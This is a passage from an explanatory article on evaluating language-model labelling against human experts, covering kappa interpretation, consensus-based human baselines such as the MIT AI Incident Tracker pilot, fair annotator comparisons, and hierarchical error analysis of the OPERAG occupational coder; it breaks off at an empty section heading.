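That calculation pools the issues from all 20 judgments. Averaging the overlap for each judgment instead gives 91.3%, because a few judgments account for most of the ten issues that the second expert left out. Pooling gives more weight to judgments with many issues, while averaging weights all judgments equally. Averaging also requires a rule for items that neither rater labeled, where the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers usually count these as full agreement, which can raise the average a lot if there are many of them.

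Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance. Two random lists would rarely overlap with a taxonomy of 690 categories, but they often would with ten categories and long lists. One solution is Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 minus the Jaccard overlap as the penalty for each pair of lists.

### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often translate kappa into words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls agreement "poor" if kappa is 0 or below, and splits the range from 0 to 1 into five bands of equal width. A kappa of up to 0.20 is "slight", and the next two bands, which end at 0.40 and 0.60, are "fair" and "moderate". Above those, agreement is "substantial" as far as 0.80 and "almost perfect" beyond it.

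Landis and Koch offered the bands as a practical guide. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary.

Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter than Landis and Koch's for kappa. He asked for at least 0.800 and allowed tentative conclusions down to 0.667, but said the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's cut-offs. Neither scale adjusts for the number of categories or how skewed they are, although both affect the score.

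The bands apply to kappa, but researchers often use them for AC1 as well. For the skewed set of jobs, the agreement would then be "moderate" by kappa, "substantial" by PABAK and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that researchers should stop using the bands for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide for radiologists, also calls the practice inappropriate.

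The words used to describe kappa values are even less reliable when the sample is small. By a common approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa in the skewed set runs from 0.12 to 0.77, or from "slight" to "substantial". In the balanced set, which has the same number of jobs and the same percent agreement, it runs from 0.68 to 0.92.

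## Setting a target from human agreement

A researcher who knows that a model's kappa is 0.55 still has to decide whether that is good enough. One common answer is to use the experts' own agreement as the target, or human baseline. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Two or more experts label the same items separately, and the researcher calculates how far they agree.
2. The experts settle their disagreements, which gives one consensus label per item.
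3. The researcher scores the model against the consensus labels with the same measure.
4. Where the model scores well below the experts, the researcher revises the prompt and scores it again.

The idea is that nobody can expect a model to match the experts more closely than they match each other. But steps 1 and 3 measure different things, and the difference usually favours the model.

### The AI Incident Tracker pilot

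The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that followed all four steps.

The pilot used ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains in MIT's risk taxonomy and three more from the domains with the most incidents in the database. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident using the same instructions the models received. They could not use outside information or anything they already knew about the incidents. Afterwards they discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels.

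MIT then scored eight models against those labels. One was Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The seven possible replacements were three newer models from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Each incident had to be classified under five taxonomies:

| Taxonomy | What the rater decides | Ratings for ten incidents | Models with the original prompt |
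| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types of harm | 100 | Several beat the reviewers' agreement |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which risk tier of the European Union's AI law applies | 10 | Four of the eight scored below zero |
| Causal | When in the AI system's life the harm arose, and whether it was intentional | 30 | All eight beat the reviewers' agreement |
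| Domain | One of seven kinds of risk | 10 | Most were close to the reviewers' agreement |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower kinds of risk | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

MIT measured agreement using kappa with quadratic weights for the two taxonomies with ordered categories, and the percentage of exact matches for the other three. Kappa between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level. MIT attributes their disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement.

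Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B had negative kappas on the EU AI Act risk level, which is worse than chance. MIT's explanation that the models couldn't tell the definitions of the tiers apart fits this result better than its suggestion that they did badly partly because the human baseline was high. A high baseline can explain why a model misses the target, but not why its own kappa is below zero. Of the mistakes, 43% were too high and 57% too low, so telling the models to be stricter or more lenient wouldn't have fixed them.

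MIT therefore had Opus 4.6 read the reasons each model gave for its risk ratings, especially where the ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification on its own and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. MIT tested the new prompts on the same ten incidents that had led to the changes, and plans to hold back other incidents for a later check. Because Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications, they may also suit it better than other models.

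MIT also ran each model three times on every incident to measure self-consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating 94% of the time on average across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat the harm severity target, which at 0.31 is low enough for a model that often changes its answer to pass.

### Why the consensus makes the target easier

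MIT compared the models with the consensus, but it compared the reviewers with each other. A simple calculation shows why that matters.

Suppose two experts sort incidents into seven categories. Each is right 80% of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and a mistaken expert is equally likely to choose any of the six wrong categories. They agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

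0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.647

The target is therefore 64.7%, although each expert is right 80% of the time. If the experts' discussion always finds the right label, a model that is right 70% of the time matches the consensus on 70% of incidents. It beats the target even though it is less accurate than either expert.

Scoring the model against one expert at a time gives a different result. For any two raters with accuracies a and b, and K categories, the formula under the same assumptions is

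agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (K − 1)

The model's rate of agreement with each expert is 0.7 × 0.8 + (0.3 × 0.2) / 6, or 57%. The experts agree with each other more often.

Correcting for chance doesn't help. If the seven categories are equally common, the experts' kappa with each other is 0.59 and the model's kappa with the consensus is 0.65.

The less accurate the experts are, the more misleading the target becomes:

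| Accuracy of each expert | Agreement between them, which is also the accuracy a model needs to pass | How often a model that just passes agrees with each expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 37.8% |
| 60% | 38.7% | 27.3% |

The problem gets worse as the consensus gets more accurate. Careful discussion therefore makes this target easier to beat, even though it gives better labels. If the experts settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the consensus would be right 80% of the time, and the 70% model would match it 57% of the time and fail. If they always settled on the right answer when one of them had it, the consensus would be right 96% of the time, and the model would match it 67.4% of the time and pass.

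Researchers can also use the table in reverse, to estimate the experts' accuracy from how often they agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the observed agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. For two equally accurate experts who make independent mistakes, the limit is the square root of their agreement. An agreement of 64.7% gives a limit of 80.4%, so researchers could say that a model beat the experts only if it was right more than 80.4% of the time. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and their accuracy is further below the limit.

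The tracker's models passed the test on harm severity, causes and domains, but the comparison favoured them, so those results don't show that they classify incidents as well as the reviewers. The failures on the EU AI Act risk level are stronger evidence, because the models fell short despite that advantage.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to score the model against each expert separately, average the results, and compare that average with the agreement between the experts. In the example, the model averages 57% and the experts agree 64.7% of the time, so the model correctly fails. The tracker pilot has the data for this because both reviewers recorded their own ratings before the discussion.

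*Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* compared how three people and one program marked symptoms in doctors' notes. The researchers didn't use any of the three people as the gold standard. They calculated agreement for every pair, including pairs with the program. The program agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The sample was only five notes per round, but the figures for agreement between people and agreement with the program measure the same thing.

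Scoring experts against a consensus they helped to make is also unfair, although this time the humans benefit. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* reports figures from a medical coding competition in which the reference label was the majority vote of three human coders. One coder had an F1 of about 84% against the majority, but only 74% to 76% against the second coder and 66% to 67% against the third. The first figure is so much higher because the coder's own vote counted toward the majority. The paper suggests scoring a fourth coder, who had no part in the vote, against the majority labels. In the example with two experts, a new expert as good as they are would match a perfect consensus 80% of the time, so the model's 70% would correctly appear below human performance.

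Hiring another expert costs money, and a study with three or more experts can get much the same result by leaving out one expert at a time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns this into a statistical test:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model's label or the absent annotator's label is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
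3. Test whether the model succeeds about as often as the annotator. The researcher chooses a margin by which the model may fall short, because a model is much cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it holds up against at least half of them.

The model and the absent annotator are both compared with labels that neither of them influenced, so neither has an advantage. Because the test allows a margin, passing shows only that the model is close enough to a person for its lower cost to make up the difference. The margin should be smaller when mistakes are more serious. The original experiments covered six models, four ways of prompting and ten datasets. Models passed on some tasks and failed on others, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

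The test assumes that the same people labelled every item, but in many projects each expert labels only part of the sample. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to that case. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the resulting mixed panel isn't meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. In simulations, where the researchers knew whether the model was better or worse than the humans, the method made more correct decisions than existing tests. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

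### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many researchers treat human agreement as the highest score a model can reach. If that were true, a model that reached the target could not improve any further.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the belief that human agreement limits how well a machine can score. They searched the literature on language processing themselves and also hired a professional search service. They found several papers that state the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none that cites a source for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the level of agreement between human annotators. For these systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. One of the systems detected lies in recordings of real trials,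 a task on which people rarely agree because they do only slightly better than chance.

Some of the 20 probably benefited from the unequal comparison. Boguslav and Cohen describe a competition to find dates and events in hospital notes. Many systems scored higher than the agreement between two annotators, but only a few scored higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who decided the final labels.

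Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed that problem by simulating the annotators. In their first experiment, each item has a number, and a higher number makes an annotator more likely to label the item "yes". Two simulated annotators apply this rule with random variation, so they often disagree on the same item. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and tested it on 100 new items. They compared the model with each annotator separately and averaged the two results, which is the fair method.

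Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 with each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between annotators. The model scored higher because it learned which answer was more likely for each item and always gave that answer, while the annotators' answers varied randomly.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the annotators less random, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", and withheld from the model some of the information the annotators used. The model still beat the annotators' agreement under a broad range of conditions, but it fell short when it lacked information that mattered a lot to the annotators.

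In the example of the two experts, too, a model that is right 90% of the time would agree with each expert 72.3% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with each 80% of the time. Both rates are higher than the 64.7% rate at which the experts agree with each other. A score against one expert is limited by that expert's own accuracy, not by how often the experts agree.

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* argues that human agreement is roughly an upper limit on a classifier's score. It compared the scores of classifiers trained to sort posts by sentiment with the annotators' agreement. The classifiers came close to that agreement on three datasets, including the Polish and Slovenian posts, and were well below it on three others, including the English posts. None of the classifiers exceeded human agreement, but the results don't rule out that a better one could.

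Human agreement helps to predict how well a model will do. In Boguslav and Cohen's data, the systems that beat human agreement scored higher on tasks where the humans agreed more, with a correlation of 0.81. *SemClinBr*, a paper on labelling Portuguese medical notes, quotes an earlier study which concluded that agreement shows "how hard a recognition task is" rather than setting an upper limit.

The weaker claim that disagreement limits what a researcher can measure is also partly true. If the reference labels come from one expert who is right 80% of the time, improving a model's accuracy from 95% to 100% raises its score only from 76.2% to 80%.

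Believing that programs can't score above human agreement can waste money. Richie and colleagues describe a research team that noticed programs for judging how closely words are related had reached human agreement on the existing test sets. The team concluded that those sets could no longer help researchers make progress, and paid for a new one.

### Medical reports in three languages

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used human agreement as a benchmark on a much larger scale. They had 15 open models fill in fixed fields, such as tumour size or disease type, from the text of pathology and radiology reports. They tried six ways of prompting with each model. Each score below is an average over all the fields for that disease:

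| Reports | Number of reports | Human raters | Best model | Humans with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurodegenerative diseases, Dutch | 948 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, English | 300 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, Dutch | 327 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanomas, Dutch | 1,252 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcomas, Czech | 80 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The best models also scored 0.89 on colorectal liver metastases and 0.95 on liver tumours, but a single person annotated each set, so there is no human agreement to compare these scores with.

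Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the models perform about as well as expert annotators. But they scored the models against the consensus and the humans against each other before the consensus, so the models had the easier test. The model had its largest lead on the melanoma reports, where it scored 0.81 and the humans scored 0.76. If 0.76 were a plain agreement rate, the raters could be right up to 87% of the time under the square-root rule, which is more often than the model. This is only a rough check because the real scores mix several measures. Each model score is also the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt, while the human scores had no such selection and often came from a small subset of the reports.

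Scores also differ widely between fields, which the averages don't show. The model scored 0.97 on whether a melanoma was ulcerated, while the humans scored 0.80 with each other. Two people who each get one report in ten wrong would agree on only about 82% of yes-or-no questions, so the human figure could reflect mistakes that the consensus corrected. The model scored 0.30 on whether a report had been revised, while the humans scored 0.59. The model passed the target for melanomas overall, but someone who needed to know about revisions couldn't use its answers. Each field should therefore have its own target.

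Spaanderman and colleagues also write that the subjectivity of the tasks often limits performance. Their melanoma results don't fit this claim well, since the model scored well above human agreement on several fields.

### When the experts barely agree

A fair comparison can still produce a worthless target if the experts hardly agree. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested programs that propose research questions in astronomy. The programs used papers published before a cut-off date. A model then read later papers and classified each question by whether they had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

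To check the model's labels, two humans labelled 90 questions from the same abstracts without seeing the model's answers. One was a professional annotation team. The other was a non-expert who had worked on one of the programs. Their kappa with each other was 0.17. Mao also collected labels from five models:

| Rater | Kappa with the professional team | Kappa with the non-expert | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
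| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

Mao correctly points out that all five models agreed with the professional team at least as well as the non-expert did, but omits that no model agreed with the non-expert as well as the professional team did. When the two agreement scores are averaged, only GPT-4.1 reaches the target of 0.17.

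A kappa of 0.26 is too low for nearly any use, whichever comparison is right. Mao concludes that the categories are the problem, and that a new version needs fewer labels, conditions a reader can check, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a model on it.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60 and the same label for 67 of the 90 questions. A researcher who compared only the two models would have thought the labels more than three times as reliable as they were. Like the two models that coded the YouTube comments, they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

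Some large projects take their target from a model. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion web pages with a small classifier trained on a larger model's labels. The classifier's agreement score is within 3% of the larger model's. This shows that the classifier is a good substitute for the larger model, but not that either labels pages as a person would.

### OPERAG and its human coders

OPERAG's final code matched the expert code for 42.6% of the AsiaLymph jobs. Pairs of coding centres that had coded the same data by hand agreed on 51% to 56% of jobs. Langezaal and colleagues describe OPERAG as approaching human level, although they acknowledge it didn't reach the human range.

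This comparison is also unequal, because OPERAG was scored against the codes left after a third expert had resolved disagreements, while the centres were scored against each other. By the square-root rule, centres that agree on 51% to 56% of jobs could each be right on up to 71% to 75% of them. If OPERAG's mistakes were independent of theirs, it would match any one centre on only about 31% of jobs. The actual rate is probably higher, since everyone is more likely to make mistakes on a vague job description. Even so, the gap between OPERAG and the centres is wider than the published 8 to 13 points.

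Part of the gap between OPERAG and the coders probably comes from missing information. OPERAG read only the English translations, and converting the coders' labels to ISCO-88 may have introduced codes that don't follow from the English text. Langezaal and colleagues think the coders may also have looked up how large companies were, which helps to separate directors from general managers. OPERAG couldn't do this. But the coders had no previous experience and learned on the job through feedback, so experienced coders might have set a higher target.

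The top-2 hit rate after reranking was 55.8%, which is within the human range. But it has the same problem as the top-3 rate, since each coder gives only one code. Suppose that a job description fits 3433 (bookkeepers) and 4121 (accounting and bookkeeping clerks) equally well. Two coders who each have to pick one will agree half the time. A model that lists both will have a top-2 hit rate of 100%, although it is no better at choosing between them. To compare the top-2 rate fairly with human agreement, the researcher would have to ask each coder for a second choice and count how often one coder's two choices included the other's first choice.

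Agreement rates from other studies are unsuitable as a target too. Langezaal and colleagues cite reviews in which human coders agreed on 42% to 71% of jobs, or on 44% to 89%. OPERAG's score is just inside the first range and just below the second. These ranges mix different classifications, languages and kinds of job description, so the target has to come from people who coded the same jobs.

### Fixed cut-offs

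The alternative to a human target is a fixed number chosen before scoring starts. According to *SemClinBr*, computational linguists often use thresholds similar to Krippendorff's, 0.8 for good agreement and 0.67 for tolerable. The study of neurological symptoms counts 90% raw agreement between people as high.

A model can meet a human target and fail a fixed cut-off, or the reverse. On the tracker's harm severity ratings, a model with a weighted kappa of 0.50 would beat the reviewers' 0.31 but fail a cut-off of 0.67. If two experts had a kappa of 0.95 on an easy task, a model with 0.82 would pass the cut-off while making far more mistakes than they do.

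The same cut-off also doesn't suit every purpose. *SemClinBr* cites research showing that programs can learn well from labels with low agreement, and that agreement of 0.8 doesn't guarantee good results. AsiaLymph's coders would have a kappa of a little over 0.5 at the four-digit level, well below 0.67. Epidemiologists still use such imperfect codes because the alternative is often to have none.

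Cut-offs are more useful for checking the experts than for checking the model. If the experts' agreement falls below the cut-off, the researcher should rewrite the codebook before scoring any model, as Mao recommends for the astronomy labels. If the experts pass, the researcher can compare the model with each of them in turn. The researcher should fix both the cut-off and the margin allowed to the model before seeing any scores. Otherwise, someone with a model at 0.50 on harm severity could report whichever test it passes.

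## Errors of detail and errors of category

The right fix for a model that misses its target depends on the kind of mistake it makes. OPERAG gives the wrong code to 57.4% of the AsiaLymph jobs. For example, it coded some industrial-machinery mechanics as mechanics of an unspecified kind, and some bookkeepers as clerks. Each mistake counts as one error in the accuracy score. A better instruction about how detailed the code should be might fix the mechanics' codes, but it wouldn't fix the bookkeepers'.

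### Sorting a wrong answer

When the categories form a tree, a program can sort wrong answers by their position in it. For ISCO-88, the steps are:

1. Look up both codes in the full list and drop any zeros that only mark missing levels. 6110 becomes 611 and 4100 becomes 41, but 1210 stays as it is because it's a real unit group.
2. If the two codes are now the same, the answer is correct.
3. If the reference label starts with the answer, the answer is an ancestor of the label, so it's too broad.
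4. If the answer starts with the reference label, the answer is a descendant of the label, so it's too specific.
5. Otherwise, the answer is on another branch. The first digit that differs shows where the paths part. If only the last digit differs, the two codes are siblings, meaning that they share a parent.

Granularity errors are answers on the right branch that are too broad or too specific, while category errors are answers on another branch, including siblings of the correct category. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, call answers that are too broad "under-specialization" and answers that are too specific "over-specialization". In their example, an item belongs in category 3.1, and ordinary accuracy penalises the answers 3 and 1 equally, although 3 is the parent of 3.1 and 1 is on another branch.

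If the codes don't spell out the path, as in the disease taxonomy Mondo, the program needs a list of each category's ancestors instead.

Here are four of OPERAG's most common confusions, sorted by this rule:

| Expert's code | OPERAG's code | Share of jobs with the expert's code | Type of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6110 Market gardeners and crop growers | 6111 Field crop and vegetable growers | 47.3% | Too specific by one level |
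| 7233 Agricultural- or industrial-machinery mechanics | 7230 Machinery mechanics, kind unknown | 41.7% | Too broad by one level |
| 1210 Directors and chief executives | 1314 General managers in wholesale and retail trade | 21.8% | Another sub-major group |
| 3433 Bookkeepers | 4121 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 55.5% | Another major group |

Langezaal and colleagues attribute the errors on crop growers to the model's tendency to choose detailed codes even when the description doesn't support them. The prompt instructs the model to choose a specific code only if the description rules out the sibling codes, and to choose the parent otherwise. The model often didn't follow this rule for crop growers, and OPERAG coded only 3.9% of these jobs correctly.

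The paper gives no specific cause for the errors on mechanics, but the same rule may be responsible. The prompt illustrates it with an engine technician who should get the general code for vehicle mechanics because the type of vehicle is unknown. A model that followed this example closely would also give a general code to many industrial mechanics.

They suggest two causes for the errors on directors. The descriptions rarely mention company size, which separates directors from general managers, so the model often chose codes for smaller companies. The search step adds to the problem because ISCO-88 divides general managers by industry, so a title such as "factory chief" resembles those entries more than it resembles the entry for directors. The three wrong codes that OPERAG gave directors most often are all for general managers and together account for 47.6% of the directors.

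For the bookkeepers, the missing information is skill level. OPERAG coded only 2.3% of them correctly and 20.2% as accountants (2411), who are a skill level above them.

### Accuracy at each level

Comparing only the first digit of each code, then the first two and so on, shows how far down the tree OPERAG's answers stay correct:

| Digits compared | Accuracy | Jobs that first go wrong at this digit | Accuracy among jobs with all earlier digits right |
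| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70.7% | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| First two | 64.7% | 6.0% | 91.5% |
| First three | 55.8% | 8.9% | 86.2% |
| All four | 42.6% | 13.2% | 76.3% |

The last two columns show that about half of OPERAG's wrong codes (29.3 of 57.4 points) are already wrong at the first digit. When it gets the major group right, it usually gets the sub-major group right too, and the next large share of errors appears at the fourth digit.

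Similar jobs can belong to different major groups, as bookkeepers and clerks do, which helps explain why choosing among only ten major groups causes the most errors. OPERAG also coded 30.1% of sewing-machine operators (8263) as people who sew by trade (7436), and 16.6% of the growers in 6110 as farm labourers (9211).

On the same breakdown, CASCOT, an older program that matches the wording of job titles, got 58.1%, 51.4%, 33.3% and 26.0% at the four levels. When it had the first three digits right, it got the fourth right 78% of the time, about as often as OPERAG. OPERAG's lead therefore comes from the higher levels of the tree, although the jobs for which CASCOT had three digits right may have been easier.

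### Zeros that look like categories

The table's figures probably come from a plain comparison of digits, which would misclassify some errors. OPERAG coded 42.8% of stenographers and typists (4111) as office clerks (4100). By the sorting rule, this answer is two levels too broad but contains nothing false. A comparison of digits would record it as the wrong minor group because the codes differ at the third digit, even though no minor group 410 exists.

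The same problem affects the fourth digit. Codes 7230 and 7233 look like siblings, as do 6110 and 6111, but in both pairs one code is the parent of the other.

To see how much this matters, we can apply the sorting rule to all the confusions that Langezaal and colleagues list. They give the three most frequent wrong codes for each of 28 common unit groups and broader groups, which makes 84 pairs. Multiplying each pair's share by the size of its group gives these approximate totals:

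| Type of error | Share of all jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Too broad | 3.9% |
| Too specific | 3.5% |
| Sibling unit group | 0.3% |
| Another minor group | 2.3% |
| Another sub-major group | 1.5% |
| Another major group | 7.8% |

These pairs cover about a third of OPERAG's errors, and nearly 40% of those are errors of detail. The effect is greatest at the fourth digit. Listed errors that match on the first three digits make up about 6.5% of all jobs, and only about one in twenty of them is a true sibling. The rest are on the right branch at the wrong level. Errors of detail therefore account for at least two fifths of the 13.2 points that OPERAG loses at the fourth digit, and comparing digits would count them all as wrong categories.

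Not every taxonomy allows a label that is too broad. In the American version of ICD-10, the medical classification, only the most detailed codes are valid for billing, so a system that follows the rules can't make this error, and its near misses are siblings of the correct code. *KREL* (2026) reports that siblings of a correct code made up 22% to 33% of the wrong codes from three medical coding systems.

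### Partial credit

A single score can also give credit for answers that are partly right. Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili (2005), in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, treat every label as including all its ancestors, and then calculate precision and recall on the expanded sets:

hierarchical precision = categories in both sets / categories in the answer's set

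hierarchical recall = categories in both sets / categories in the reference label's set

In the typist example, the reference label 4111 expands to 4, 41, 411 and 4111, and the answer 4100 expands to 4 and 41. Both of the answer's categories are correct, so hierarchical precision is 2/2, or 1. They are two of the label's four categories, so hierarchical recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Hierarchical F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

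The table repeats this calculation for other pairs. The last column gives the number of steps between the two codes along the branches of the tree, a simpler measure that *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls tree-induced error.

| Expert's code and OPERAG's code | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7233 and 7230 (too broad) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
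| 6110 and 6111 (too specific) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4111 and 4100 (too broad by two levels) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9312 and 9313 (siblings) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1210 and 1314 (another sub-major group) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 3433 and 4121 (another major group) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8 |

Precision falls when the answer contains something false, and recall falls when it leaves something out. An answer that is merely too broad has a precision of 1. Counting steps doesn't distinguish the typist from the sibling pair, although one answer is vague and the other is wrong. Kiritchenko and colleagues also object that any two siblings are two steps apart, whether they are near the top of the tree or ten levels down, where confusing them usually does less harm.

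If every job had a four-digit code, OPERAG's average hierarchical precision and recall would both equal the average of its four accuracies, about 58%. The true figures are probably a little higher, because comparing digits gives too little credit to answers at the wrong level.

Hierarchical scores from different taxonomies aren't comparable, because a deeper tree gives more credit for the same kind of mistake. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score models that name what is in a photograph. In one of their examples, a model shown Stirling Castle answers Château de Ranrouët, a castle in another country. The answer scores 0.83 on both measures, because the two castles share every category except the most specific one. The score also counts the root, the single category at the top that contains everything. Kiritchenko and colleagues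 leave out the root, since every item belongs to it. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) also leaves out the biological ranks of kingdom and phylum, which were the same for every item in its data.

Some measures give each level of the category tree a weight, and the choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, invented two models with the same accuracy, 18%. The cautious one tended to answer too broadly. The aggressive one answered too specifically, or chose a sibling when nothing more specific existed. The aggressive model scored higher, 0.98 to 0.96, when most of the weight was near the top of the tree, but the cautious model scored higher, 0.89 to 0.74, when most of it was near the bottom. Under one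 version of the measure, a model that always chose the most distant category even outscored the cautious one. These results come from an artificial tree with 11 categories, but researchers evaluating real models face the same choice of weights.

A simpler measure is the share of wrong answers that are in the right broad group. In *H2EDL* (2026), two image classifiers were about equally good at naming the exact model of an aircraft, but one got the manufacturer right in 46.2% of its errors and the other in 38.9%. For OPERAG, 49% of the wrong codes are in the right major group.

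None of these measures reflects how researchers will use the labels. In the OPERAG study, the job exposure matrix that estimates the risk of electric shocks uses only the first three digits of a code, so confusing 7230 with 7233 does not change the estimate. Another matrix, for dusts, fumes and chemicals, has no estimates for some broad codes such as 6000, and the study counted people with those codes as unexposed. A correct but broad code could therefore cause a farmer exposed to pesticides to be counted as unexposed, while a wrong code for a similar job might still record the exposure.

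### Ordered categories

Ordered categories have no branches, so the size of an error is the distance between the two scores. *MetaPersona* (2026), which predicts survey answers on five-point scales, uses mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = sum of the distances between the model's scores and the reference scores / number of items

If two models each match the expert on 70 of 100 ratings, but one misses the remaining 30 by one step and the other by three, their mean absolute errors are 0.3 and 0.9. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports mean absolute error alongside exact accuracy to distinguish near misses from larger errors.

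*MetaPersona* also reports within-one accuracy, the share of answers no more than one step from the reference score. A program can do well on this measure without reading the input. If the reference scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a program that always answers 3 is within one step 60% of the time. Its mean absolute error is 1.2, compared with 1.6 for random guessing, so it beats chance on both measures.

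The direction of the errors matters too, because a model that usually grades one step too high may only need a stricter instruction. The size of an error is an imperfect guide to how serious it is. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses quadratic weights, on the grounds that nearby grades are more alike than distant ones. That is reasonable for most of the scale, but a one-step error matters much more to a student if it crosses the pass mark.

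### Five types of false positive

An answer's position in the tree shows how far it is from the label, but not why the model gave it. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, propose FP-TAX, a scheme that combines the distance from the label with the reason for the error. It covers false positives, which are labels that the model gave and the reference set lacks.

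Their data are passages from biology papers that a model had labelled with biological processes from the Gene Ontology, a large taxonomy of what genes do. They drew 20 passages at random from a set of 500. The passages had 37 reference labels and 104 apparent false positives. Before sorting these, Liu and colleagues checked each one against its passage and found that 18 were correct labels missing from the reference set. They sorted the other 86 in three steps:

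1. Is the label an ancestor or descendant of a concept that the passage supports, and wrong only in its level? If so, it's a granularity mismatch.
2. If not, does it belong to an unrelated branch? If so, it's a semantic scope shift.
3. If not, what is missing from the evidence? The answer gives one of the three remaining types.

| Type | What the model did | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
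| Granularity mismatch | Chose the wrong level on the right branch | "Photoreceptor cell development" for a passage about one part of the cell | 11 |
| Semantic scope shift | Chose a different kind of process | Memory instead of learning | 5 |
| Context over-generalization | Took one observation as evidence of a whole process | "Animal organ development" for the same photoreceptor passage | 31 |
| Lexical triggering | Reacted to a keyword | "Male gonad development" because the text mentions a testis | 11 |
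| Inferential overreach | Added a cause or mechanism that the text doesn't state | "Apoptotic process", a form of cell death, because the text mentions degeneration | 28 |

Over-generalization and overreach make up 59 of the 86 true errors, or 69%. The paper gives 56.7% because it divides by all 104 apparent errors, including the 18 correct labels. By either measure, the model's errors came mostly from reading too much into the passage, and only 16 were at the wrong level or on an unrelated branch.

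The sample is too small for the exact shares to mean much. One passage produced 13 of the 104 apparent errors, five of them overreach, and errors from the same passage probably share a cause. Liu and colleagues report no agreement score for the sorting, and the last three types must be hard to tell apart. For example, a model's step from "degeneration" to cell death could come from reasoning or just from an association with the word.

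### What each type suggests fixing

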